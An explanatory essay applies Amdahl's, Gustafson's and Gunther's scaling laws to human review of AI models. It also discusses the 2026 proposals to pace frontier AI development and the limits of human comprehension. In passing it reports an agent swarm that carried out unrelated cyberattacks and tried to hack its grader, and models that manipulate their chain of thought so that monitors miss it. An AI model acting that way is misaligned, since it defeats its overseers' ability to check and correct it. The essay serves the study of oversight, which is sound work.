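# Serial limits on human comprehension, and whether oversight of AI can be done in parallel

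## What is the claim that adding people cannot speed up oversight?

Companies that build large AI models review each new model before they release it or go on to a stronger one. Their own staff and outside evaluators test what the model can do, look for dishonest or dangerous behaviour, and report to whoever decides what happens next. The review takes time, and developers either wait for it to finish or move ahead without its results. If a laboratory assigned a hundred reviewers to a new model instead of ten, would they finish ten times sooner?

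One view is that adding reviewers would speed up the work somewhat, but that the gains would then run out, because parts of the job have to happen in order and somebody has to understand the results as a whole. The other view is that reviewing a model is like many other large projects, which go faster with more people if somebody organises them well. Much of the current argument about slowing AI down depends on which view is closer to the truth, because a careful laboratory can hire more people if it is short of them, but has to wait if the limit is time.

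Oversight is the human work of finding out what an AI system does and why, and of deciding whether its developer may use it, train it further or build a successor. It includes two activities that are easily confused, checking and understanding. Checking means establishing that a particular claim or piece of work is correct or meets a test. For example, a reviewer who sends a model 500 requests for malware and counts the refusals is checking. Understanding means knowing how a system's parts fit together well enough to explain the system and predict what it will do in new cases. The reviewer might count the refusals without understanding the model, but would understand something about it if they could predict which rewording of a 501st request would get through, and why.

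Parallel work consists of steps that different people can do at the same time, as when one reviewer tests for malware while another tests for help with dangerous biology. In serial work, each step needs the result of the one before, so people cannot divide up the steps and start them all at once. For example, a reviewer sees a model behave suspiciously well on a test, guesses that it has recognised the test as a test, designs a version without the telltale signs, and runs it. Only then does the reviewer know what to try next.

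Integration means combining separate findings into one judgment about the whole system. Suppose one reviewer finds that a model is good at breaking into computers, a second finds that it sometimes tries to cheat the program that grades its work, and a third finds that the monitoring software misses some of these attempts. Each finding might be tolerable alone, but none of the three reviewers has looked at whether they are tolerable together.

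### The two arguments

The serial argument runs as follows.

1. Safe development requires that people understand each AI system before anyone builds a stronger one.
2. Reaching that understanding includes steps that nobody can divide: inquiries in which each result sets the next question, and the integration at the end.
3. So past some number of reviewers, extra staff cannot replace time.
4. So safe development has a top speed, and no hiring budget raises it.

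The step from 2 to 3 is almost arithmetic, and Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design, gives the exact bound. Under Brooks's law, a rule of thumb from software engineering, adding people can even make a late project later. The step from 3 to 4 relies on two assumptions that the premises don't support. The first is that each new system requires a new chain of serial work, and the second is that AI tools cannot shorten that chain. If most of what people learned about one model carried over to the next, later reviews could be much quicker. The argument also doesn't establish how long the chain takes. It would change the whole industry if it took a year, but three days would constrain nobody.

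The opposing argument starts from the decision that a review has to support.

1. That decision rests on many separable questions, such as whether the model can help with a biological weapon and whether it cheats on its tests.
2. Specialists can answer most of these at the same time, and largely by checking.
3. Large projects already work although nobody knows everything. No engineer carries a whole airliner in their head.
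4. So more reviewers, well organised, mean shorter reviews, and the real limits are money, hiring and access.

People who hold this second view can attack the serial argument at premise 1 or at premise 2. At premise 1 they can say that a developer needs good evidence that a system is safe enough, and that checking can supply it. There is something to this. Jakub Pachocki is chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, compares the study of AI models to neuroscience: researchers find small mechanisms, but the overall action of the system escapes any description they can fully understand. If premise 1 demanded full understanding, then, no laboratory would ever have met it. It has to mean enough understanding for the decision at hand, and "enough" then carries most of the weight. Pachocki also thinks a satisfactory theory of how models generalise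 from their training is unlikely to come soon, at least without help from more powerful AI, and concludes that testing alignment methods is arguably more important at present than the methods themselves. (Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to try to do the right thing by human standards.)

The dispute over premise 2 is narrower. Almost everyone would accept that some steps are serial, but people disagree about how long the longest chain of these steps is, and whether integration has to happen in one mind or an organisation can do it with documents, meetings and a division of responsibility.

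Defenders of the serial argument dispute that the questions are separable. They worry about whole-system properties, which show only when the parts are considered together, so a reviewer of one part can miss them. The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident in the summer of 2026 gives this worry some support. A swarm of AI agents, programs in which a model acts on its own over many steps, carried out cyberattacks unrelated to their task. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes agents that sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the "grader" that scored them. Someone reading one agent's log at a time might not have noticed that the agents were acting as a group. Pachocki adds that the agents did respect one boundary, against trying to manipulate people. A specialist who had tested only for manipulation would therefore have passed them.

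Assigning someone to study swarms is a natural but partial answer, because it works only for the whole-system properties that people have already thought of.

Integrating evidence can also be hard for good reviewers with unusual access. METR, a research organisation that evaluates the most capable AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. This fits the serial view but doesn't establish it, since a larger or more varied team might have resolved some of the ambiguity. Secrecy, which is separate from any limit on human comprehension, also made the work harder to divide. Outsiders could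 not easily help because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

### Proposals to pace AI development

This was mostly a theoretical matter until the second half of 2026, when people who run the leading laboratories began to propose tying the speed of development to the progress of oversight. In late July, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities grow so that safety work can keep up. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as moderating when AIs above a given level of capability come into existence in a given jurisdiction.

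Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the idea in September and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within six to twelve months, a similar but more capable swarm could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

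The September plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, which Anthropic committed to immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, governments seek worldwide coordination. Amodei wants companies to take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and third parties to confirm that they have done so. He does not want to halt training.

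So the plan calls for both people and time. On this account, a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too weak to show the problems that matter. Current models are worth studying, and even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. A laboratory that believed the opposing argument might ask why it couldn't do two years' work in one with twice the staff. Premise 2 of the serial argument, if true, explains why it couldn't.

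The first step of the plan, however, favours dividing the job. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* separates what outsiders need to know into how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and where computing power goes. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations to monitor such measures and verify safety practices. Different teams could track these measures at the same time, but the results may not be enough to understand any particular model.

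*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. More reviewers could help with the first three, while the last two restrict speed directly. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects to a premise behind the essay, that operational excellence and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A large organisation can divide the work of operational excellence among many people, but operational excellence may not be enough if safety depends on somebody understanding how a new kind of mind works.

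Pachocki's proposal most directly ties the pace of AI development to how well people understand AI. The September essay predicted that the level of confidence in monitoring would increasingly limit AI progress. OpenAI relies heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less dependable as models get better at manipulating their written reasoning and at working without it. On 22 November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggested that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better, and its logarithm is the model's "loss". Developers would stop at each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone.

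Under such a rule, the pace of development depends on the speed of understanding, not on fixed dates. If laboratories could reach a milestone sooner by hiring, they would hire, and a hold might be short. Otherwise it would last as long as the longest chain of steps that each depend on the one before. The length of a hold would therefore depend heavily on what counts as a milestone. To take two hypothetical examples, many people can share the work of checking that "the monitor catches 99 per cent of planted misconduct", whereas "we can explain why the model misbehaved and predict when it will do so again" calls for understanding. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) quotes wording from the proposal that does not name a particular milestone, and notes that Pachocki specifies no adjudicator either.

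The data published with the proposal made it look urgent. OpenAI released log-perplexity for 13 of its models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the series and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the change in rate may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but grants that OpenAI had only a small amount of held-out text to measure on.

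Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and welcoming work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but lists three drawbacks to basing a limit on it, which a complete pacing regime would need to mitigate. Loss describes a model after pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns from a mass of text. It does not reflect the later stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and teaches the model to write code or solve science problems. By Mowshowitz's reading of the graph, perplexity hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, while OpenAI's models improved a great deal by other means, so a limit on loss alone would have allowed nearly all of that improvement.

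Larsen and colleagues add that companies could game the measure, and that unused algorithmic advances would accumulate under the limit, allowing a sudden jump if somebody broke it. They still favour the proposal, partly because a delay would provide "additional serial time", which, on the serial view, a laboratory cannot get by hiring.

Pachocki observes that progress on alignment and monitoring has usually been intertwined with general progress in AI. For instance, chain-of-thought monitoring became possible only with reasoning models. Some of the understanding that premise 1 requires may therefore depend on tools that come from the next system. This would complicate any plan to stop and understand first, because waiting alone would not satisfy that serial dependence.

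### How much there is to oversee

On the day it published *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI also released figures on its own use of AI agents. The best known, from *Research acceleration* (2026), is that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. Before June, total agent runtime had been below the human total.

OpenAI calculates the figure by adding up the hours that agents ran and dividing by eight to get workdays. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts it to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, a total that can exceed the length of a day because many agents run at once. OpenAI does not claim that the agents produce 3.1 days' worth of results, though a reader could easily take that from Constantin (2026), *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, which says that researchers "now get 3.1 days of machine work"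 for each day of their own. An agent may spend an hour on something a person would do in ten minutes, or the reverse. OpenAI also counts managers and infrastructure staff in the research organisation as researchers, and its agent hours cover most usage but not all of it. eWeek reports that the total includes subagents, which other agents start, but OpenAI mentions subagents only for a different statistic, the number of agents a researcher runs at the same time.

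The figure is still useful as a rough indication of how much work there is to oversee. A company that wanted a person watching each agent in real time would need about three full-time watchers for every researcher. The figure is also an average, and OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the heaviest one per cent of users had reached more than 60 agent-hours a day by June. The agents need a fair amount of attention, too. Over the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

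These pressures affect throughput, the number of reviews that people finish in a given period. More reviewers or automated monitors can relieve them, because one agent's log can usually be reviewed without waiting for another's. The serial argument concerns latency, the time from the start of one review to its end. A laboratory could hire enough people to read every log its agents produce and still wait just as long for someone to work out what the logs together imply about the model.

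## How much can extra people shorten work that has a serial part?

Suppose one person would need 500 working days to review a new model, and 100 of those days are serial work. The other 400 days can go to anyone, in any order. Five reviewers would finish the shared work in 80 days but still need 100 for the serial part, for a total of 180. Twenty would finish in 120 days, and a thousand in slightly more than 100.

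Speedup is the time one worker would need divided by the time the group needs. In this example, five reviewers give a speedup of 2.8 and twenty give 4.2, and the speedup stays below 5 however many reviewers are added.

The general formula follows from the same reasoning. Let s be the serial share of the job and n the number of workers, and count one worker's total time as 1. The serial part takes s however many people there are. The rest, 1 − s, shrinks to (1 − s)/n. So:

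speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

As n grows, the second term in the bracket approaches zero and the speedup approaches 1/s. This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, although his original paper contains no equations. Amdahl (1967) argued against people who expected to get faster computers by connecting many processors. About 40 per cent of the instructions that computers executed in production managed data, a share that had hardly changed in ten years, and this work seemed to be sequential. Amdahl thought a special-purpose machine might halve the share, to the 20 per cent used in the example above, but was very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. That would limit the speed to five to seven times that of a single processor.

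If 20 per cent of the work is serial, ten reviewers need 140 days and a hundred need 104, so ten times the staff saves about a quarter of the time.

Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing improves by nearly as much. The same goes for reviews. If a laboratory with twenty reviewers found a tool that halved the 100 serial days, its review would drop from 120 days to 70. Hiring eighty more people instead would only cut it to 104 days.

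### The longest chain

Amdahl's law treats the serial part as time when everybody else waits. In real projects, others can usually work on something else in the meantime, for example while one reviewer follows up a suspicious test result.

Computer scientists describe a job with two numbers, its work and its span. The work is the total number of person-days the job takes, and the span is the number of days needed for the longest chain of steps in which each depends on the one before. The job takes at least as long as its span, however many people work on it, and n people also need at least the work divided by n.

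With 500 days of work and a span of 100 days, five people could in principle finish in 100 days, if all the other work fitted alongside the chain. A sixth person would then add nothing. If nobody sits idle while a step is available, the project takes at most span + (work − span)/n days, where n is the number of people. On any day when somebody has nothing to do, others must already be working on every available step, so the longest remaining chain gets a day shorter. That can happen on at most 100 days, and on all the other days everyone is busy. For five people the limit is 180 days, the same figure that Amdahl's law gives. Amdahl's law therefore gives the worst case for a project run this way, and good scheduling can bring the time closer to 100 days.

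An oversight review can contain many serial inquiries and still be done largely in parallel. If it consisted of a hundred separate investigations, each with ten steps that had to be done in order, one per day, a hundred people could finish it in ten days. The argument that serial work limits oversight requires a single long chain of steps, or a long integration of the findings at the end.

Waiting also counts towards the span, even if nobody is doing anything. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) describes a crash programme to reach human-level AI as an attempt to trade money for time. The trade works badly when researchers have to tackle sub-problems in sequence, or when one sub-problem needs lengthy training in the physical world. Institutions add waits too. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give the example of the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine. A key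 meeting on its emergency authorisation in the US took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. This was possibly in part because the regulator has to give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings, which extra staff would not have shortened.

### The cost of coordination

Under Amdahl's law an extra worker never does any harm, which is too kind. Amdahl estimated that two processors sharing a memory would need about 2.2 times the hardware of one and give only 1.8 times the performance, because they would get in each other's way. Neil Gunther, a specialist in computer performance, built costs of this sort into what he calls the universal scalability law. Gunther, in *How to Quantify Scalability*, gives it as:

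speedup = n / (1 + a(n − 1) + b·n(n − 1))

Here a corresponds to the serial share, and when b is zero, the formula becomes Amdahl's law. The new term, b, represents the delay from keeping everyone's information consistent. It multiplies n(n − 1) because each of the n workers may have to exchange information with each of the n − 1 others.

The effect of b is easier to see in the reciprocal of the formula, a + (1 − a)/n + b(n − 1), which is the group's time as a fraction of one worker's time. If b is 0.002, each additional reviewer adds one day to the 500-day review, which must be subtracted from the time they save by sharing the work.

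| Reviewers | Days under Amdahl's law (s = 0.2) | Speedup | Days under Gunther's law (a = 0.2, b = 0.002) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 1.0 | 500 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 180 | 2.8 | 184 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 140 | 3.6 | 149 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 120 | 4.2 | 139 | 3.6 |
| 40 | 110 | 4.5 | 149 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 104 | 4.8 | 203 | 2.5 |

The speedup peaks when n is the square root of (1 − a)/b, which is 20 reviewers in this case. Forty reviewers are no quicker than ten, and a hundred are no quicker than four.

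Gunther developed the law for computers, where an engineer can estimate a and b by measuring throughput at half a dozen or more levels of load. He notes that it contains Brooks's law, which says that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Wide Awake Developers' *Coherence Penalty for Humans* (2018) applies Gunther's law to teams and treats b as the time people spend re-establishing a common view. Six people in a room might do this in a weekly session at a whiteboard, while a large team spread over several time zones needs documents, walkthroughs and presentations.

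Applying Gunther's formula to people is only an analogy, and it is easy to take too far. The same post describes teams that could have lost half their members and moved twice as fast. Under the formula, halving a team can double its speed only if the full team takes at least twice as long as one member working alone. Some teams may be that slow, but more likely the remark is an exaggeration or the formula doesn't fit them.

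The n(n − 1) term also assumes that everyone may need to talk to everyone else. Wide Awake Developers points out that groups on different continents hardly need to coordinate if each receives and delivers data in a fixed format, and that broadcasting a change takes less effort than explaining it to people one at a time. So b depends partly on how people are organised. How low it can go for AI reviewers depends on whether their findings fit fixed formats, and a finding that surprises everybody probably won't fit one.

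### Bigger reviews instead of quicker ones

The best-known reply to Amdahl is Gustafson's *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988), from Sandia National Laboratories in the US. It reported speedups of between 1,016 and 1,021 on three problems in physics and engineering, using a machine with 1,024 processors. Between 0.4 and 0.8 per cent of the work was serial. Even at 0.4 per cent, Amdahl's formula allows a speedup of only about 200 on that machine.

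The formula isn't wrong, but it answers a different question. Amdahl's law fixes the size of the job and asks how much sooner it ends. In practice, Gustafson argued, people who get a bigger machine take on a bigger problem, for instance by simulating the same object in finer detail, and let it run for about as long as before. The extra detail is nearly all parallel work. The serial chores, such as loading the program, stay much the same size, so their share of the job shrinks. If s′ is the share of the group's own running time that goes on serial work, then:

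scaled speedup = s′ + (1 − s′)·n

The five reviewers needed 180 days, of which 100 were serial. If their laboratory hires fifteen more but keeps the 180-day schedule, twenty people can do 1,600 person-days of work in the 80 shared days instead of 400, so the review is much deeper but no faster. The serial share of the whole job falls from 20 per cent to about 6, and the scaled speedup is 9.4.

This description fits oversight well if the time is fixed in advance, for example because a law gives outside evaluators thirty days with each model. More evaluators could then try more attacks and read more logs, and they would presumably miss less. The description doesn't help a developer who has to stop until the review is over and wants to know when that will be.

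Gustafson assumed, as a first approximation, that the serial part does not grow with the job. Loading a program takes about as long for a fine simulation as for a coarse one, but someone who has to combine four times as many findings into one judgment will probably need longer.

The serial part may also grow, but more slowly than the job. *Amdahl's law for predicting the future of multicores considered harmful* (Juurlink and Meenderinck, 2012) generalised the two laws for computer chips, and a reader of a blog post about the paper worked out what happens if the serial part grows with the square root of the job's size. In the review above, the job grew by a factor of 3.4, from 500 person-days to 1,700. The square root of 3.4 is about 1.84, so the serial part would grow from 100 days to about 184 and overrun the 180-day schedule by itself. If the serial part grew in proportion to the job, its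 share would never shrink and Amdahl's ceiling would apply again.

### Finishing more reviews

Extra people can also raise throughput by working on separate reviews. A team of ten needs 140 working days, or 28 weeks, for the review in the example, so it completes just under two a year. A laboratory with four such teams could start a new review every seven weeks and complete more than seven a year, though each would still take 28 weeks.

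Higher throughput might be all that a company with many products needs. But if nobody may build the next model until people understand the current one, there is only one review to do at a time, and three of the four teams would have nothing to work on. Throughput figures can therefore make a laboratory's oversight look faster than it is.

### Human judgment as the serial part

Two models published in 2026 apply this kind of reasoning to AI, although neither is about reviewing AI systems. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, examines how the human effort needed to direct AI agents changes as their tasks get bigger.

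The model starts from a task that consists of E separate decisions. A fraction of them, written ν, are novel, meaning that the agent cannot reliably predict what the person wants. The person has to specify those. The person also has to check the output, correct mistakes and break the task into pieces, and each of these jobs grows in proportion to E. Adding them up gives:

human effort = (ν + cᵥ + c꜀ + c_d) × E

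where the three c terms are the costs of checking, correcting and breaking up, per decision. The result rests on five assumptions, and Liang explains what happens if each one fails.

- The decisions are roughly independent. If one high-level instruction settled many smaller decisions, the person would have less to specify.
- Each decision is either novel or routine. In reality there are degrees, but this changes the result little.
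- Checking means inspecting the output. Automatic tests or formal proofs could make the human cost of checking almost constant.
- People know what they want in advance. If they find out only by seeing partial results, they have to be involved throughout.
- The agent does not learn during the task. If it did, the novel share could fall as the work went on, and human effort might grow only with the logarithm of E. Liang considers this the likeliest way for the model to fail.

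Under these assumptions, doubling the task doubles the human effort, however good the agents are. Better agents only lower the effort per decision. In one pair of simulations with 30 per cent novel decisions, a more capable agent that corrected most of its own mistakes cut human effort from 0.84 units per decision to 0.36, but total effort still grew in direct proportion to the size of the task. Liang acknowledges that the simulations illustrate the assumptions and do not prove them.

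ν behaves like the serial share in Amdahl's law. Even if agents did all the routine work instantly, a person would still have to make the novel decisions. Liang gives the example of science in which 90 per cent of the labour is routine and 10 per cent is insight. Automating the routine part could then make research about ten times faster.

Then the model brings in more people. With n people, the time to finish is:

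time = cE/n + βn + γnτ

The first term is human effort, divided among the people. The second is the work of keeping them in agreement. The third is the work of combining what they produce, which rises with τ, the factor by which agents multiply each person's output. For a task of 5,000 decisions, with parameter values that Liang chose, the fastest team has 100 people without AI and 18 when agents multiply each person's output by ten. Liang calls this an AI-era Brooks's law.

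Most of that fall, however, occurs because Liang also cuts the human effort per decision to a tenth in the ten-times case. That alone would reduce the best team size from 100 people to about 32, and the overhead of combining everyone's output accounts for the rest.

The term cE/n matters most for oversight. It divides all the human effort, including the effort spent on novel decisions, by the number of people. So in this model, human judgment is serial only in the sense that more agents can't replace it, while more people can share it. The model has no minimum time like the one in Amdahl's law, and only the need to coordinate limits how much a larger team can speed up the work. Liang also claims that scientific insight forms a chain that parallel effort cannot shorten, because each breakthrough depends on understanding the last. This serial argument doesn't follow from the equations, which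 assume that decisions are roughly independent. Opponents of the serial argument believe something close to this about the questions in a review.

### A ceiling that can rise

Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of a robot factory. No matter how many of today's engineers work on it, the factory's productivity won't double in the next ten minutes, because they have to think of improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times over. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that the usual economic models of research leave out this limit.

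Those models do include diminishing returns, typically by making the rate of progress depend on research effort raised to some power below one. If the power is one half, a hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast, and a million times as many make it a thousand times as fast. Adding researchers can speed up progress without limit in these models, whereas Amdahl's law sets a maximum speed. The two can be hard to tell apart with a few hundred researchers, but the difference becomes enormous once a company can run millions of copies of an AI researcher.

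Much of the argument about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI faster and faster, depends on whether feedback can outweigh diminishing returns. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concluded from historical data that it could. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy with fully automated software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors, and growth became explosive within six years. Bottlenecks did not overturn this result if tasks were automated fast enough. The limit in the robot factory is different because it would remain even if AI did every task.

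Trammell adds it to the standard model through a quantity called parallelization technology, which covers whatever lets people or AIs divide up research, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. Useful research effort is then the smaller of the raw effort available and the amount this technology can absorb. An accurate simulator of the factory would count as parallelization technology, because engineers could test many changes at once. Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project, also count.

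Growth after AI takes over research depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as research effort, it never limits research, and the standard conclusions hold. If it rises more slowly than effort but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later. If it rises just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may make growth faster but does not make it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell does not know which will happen and says that hardly anyone has studied the question. AI researchers could be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records instantly. That might raise the ceiling a great deal in one jump, though not to infinity.

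*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes a similar ceiling on research, set by the tasks that only humans can do. More capable AI raises the ceiling by taking over some of those tasks, but if the human share shrinks too slowly, people become the limiting factor and growth slows.

Applied to oversight, Trammell's idea weakens only part of the serial argument. At any given moment there may well be a number of reviewers beyond which hiring more doesn't help, but that number depends on their tools. Better methods for reading a model's internal workings, or a shared format for findings, could let more people work at once, so a laboratory might shorten its reviews by investing in tools after hiring had stopped helping. Developing those tools also takes time, some of it serial.

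### What happened when AI agents divided the work

Researchers can test teams of AI agents far more cheaply than teams of people. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, testing 260 combinations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. The first kind of team had a coordinator, the second had agents that debated with one another, and the third had both. In the fourth, the agents worked alone and their answers were joined together at the end. Each team had the same total budget of tokens, the units of text that a model processes, as the single agent it was compared with.

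On financial analysis, a single agent succeeded 35 per cent of the time and a team with a coordinator 63 per cent, a relative gain of 81 per cent. The work was easy to divide, because one agent could read the regulatory news, another could read the company's filings and a third could assess the effect on operations. The coordinator then combined their findings. Teams that simply joined their answers gained 57 per cent, so most of the benefit came from dividing the work, though integration added a good deal.

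Every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by between 39 and 70 per cent, on a planning task from the game Minecraft. A single agent could make a stone wall in three moves, by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. Only the third had anything useful to do, and the other two used up the budget on messages.

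Kim and colleagues measured success on a fixed budget, so their results aren't speedups. They suggest that dividing a sequential job can make the answer worse. Amdahl's law doesn't cover this, since it assumes that the group does the job as well as one worker would. This possibility is worrying for oversight, where a bad review may be harder to notice than a late one.

Another possible reason for the contrast is that single agents were better at the planning task (57 per cent) than at finance. Across the experiment, teams tended to help less where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. This can't fully explain the contrast, because single agents scored 52 per cent on a set of software repairs and teams did only 2 to 15 per cent worse there. Most of the teams were also small, and the models are from 2025 and well behind current ones, which might notice when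 a job isn't worth dividing.

The coordination overhead, at least, looks familiar. A single agent took about 7 turns per task, a team with a coordinator took 28, and a team that combined a coordinator with debate took 44. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve in which the number of turns grows roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.7, not far below the square in Gunther's formula. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) also reports a turning point, for agents building applications. Tokens used per agent fell as the team grew to about eight, then rose. Token use doesn't measure speed, however, so the fastest team might have been larger or smaller.

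### How large is the serial share?

All of these formulas take the serial share as an input, so somebody has to estimate it separately. Going from ten reviewers to a hundred would shorten a review by about 8 per cent if the serial share were 50 per cent, but would make it more than five times as fast if the share were 1 per cent.

Guesses about the serial share can be badly off. Amdahl had ten years of instruction counts and thought that 20 per cent was about as low as the share was likely to go, even on a specialised machine. Two decades later, the serial shares of Gustafson's problems were under 1 per cent. The share depends on the job and how it is done, and Gustafson's problems were different ones, chosen partly because they suited the machine.

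It can also be hard to predict which jobs can be divided. Kim and colleagues scored their tasks for complexity, partly to capture how much each step depended on earlier ones. The finance task, where teams did best, scored 0.41, and the planning task, where they did worst, scored 0.42. The researchers saw how the two tasks differed only when they looked at how agents had done the work.

A laboratory could do something similar for its own reviews by recording which steps had to wait for which others, and for how long. That would give the span of a completed review with the tools and methods used at the time. It would be harder to record the thinking one reviewer does between having all the results and understanding them.

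## What limits how fast one person can understand a new system?

Suppose a programmer joins a project and wants to know why its web server sometimes loses a request. They read some of the code and keep a few parts in mind together: a queue, a timer, and the function that empties the queue. After a while they think of these as one thing, "the retry mechanism". The programmer now has a mental model, a rough picture of how the server works that they can use to make predictions. They predict that a slow disk will make the server lose a request, test this, and find that it doesn't. The model is wrong somewhere, so they go back to the code with a more specific question.

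A helper could do some of the reading, but the programmer can't group parts they haven't seen, or be surprised by an outcome if they had no expectation. The next thing they read depends on what surprised them. One person therefore has to do these steps in order, and may repeat them dozens of times.

Psychologists have fairly good figures for the early steps. The last step, correcting a mental model, probably has no useful general figure, because the time it takes depends on how wrong the model was and how long each test takes to run.

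### Taking in material and holding it

Marc Brysbaert's 2019 meta-analysis of 190 studies found that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average, with most between 175 and 300. Listeners still understand speech well at up to 275 words a minute, and *A Lingering Question Addressed* reports that people's reading rate is very close to their most efficient listening rate. The limit is therefore probably how fast people can make sense of language, rather than how fast their eyes can take in words.

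At 238 words a minute, a 70,000-word safety report takes about five hours. That is a small part of a review that lasts weeks.

Working memory, what a person can hold in mind and use at one moment, is a tighter limit. An often-quoted estimate from the 1950s was about seven items. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) brought together evidence for a lower figure of three to five chunks, averaging about four. A chunk is a group of items that someone has learned to treat as one, as most Americans do with the letters F, B and I.

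The figure of four applies when people can't rehearse or group the items. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes experiments in which people who couldn't silently repeat a list recalled about three chunks, whether these were single words or pairs they had learned. But bigger chunks don't always help. When people could rehearse and had to recall the words in order, they managed about eight words, whether or not the words came in learned pairs.

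People also forget the links between items more easily than the items themselves. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, gave people lists of words and then asked for one of them. Longer lists produced more mistakes, but the wrong answer was nearly always another word from the same list. People still knew which words they had seen but had lost track of where each one went. If this holds outside word lists, a reviewer could remember every finding about a model and still mix up which finding explained which.

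Notes and diagrams help a great deal because they let a person record a hundred findings. The person can still think about only a few at a time, so they use the notes to break one impossible comparison into many small ones, done in sequence.

### Ten bits a second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates the speed of human thought and action in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An expert typist types about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

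Blindfolded Rubik's cube solving can show how fast a person takes in information when finger speed isn't the limit. One champion studied the cube for 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the champion took in 65 bits, or 11.8 bits a second. Memory champions took in between 5 and 18 bits a second. By comparison, the light-sensitive cones of one eye can send about 1.6 billion bits a second.

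Zheng and Meister also argue that deliberate thought is strictly serial. Even chess grandmasters examine possible moves one at a time. Meister told Scientific American that the gap between the senses and behaviour would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, and that almost nothing is known about why they can't. Dividing the work among 1,000 reviewers is attractive because they can think in parallel, but they can only share their thoughts by talking and writing, at much the same slow rate.

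Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected in The New York Times (2024) that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including them would make the rate vastly higher. But Sauerbrei accepts the low figure for conscious tasks, which are the ones that matter for reviewing.

A more relevant objection is that people might think faster than they can act. Meister replies, in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, that perception also runs at about 10 bits a second, so fingers and voices aren't the bottleneck. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, is less sure, because all the measurements come from people using their own bodies on fixed tasks. A faster inner stream of plans or meanings could still exist, and how fast it might be is an open empirical question.

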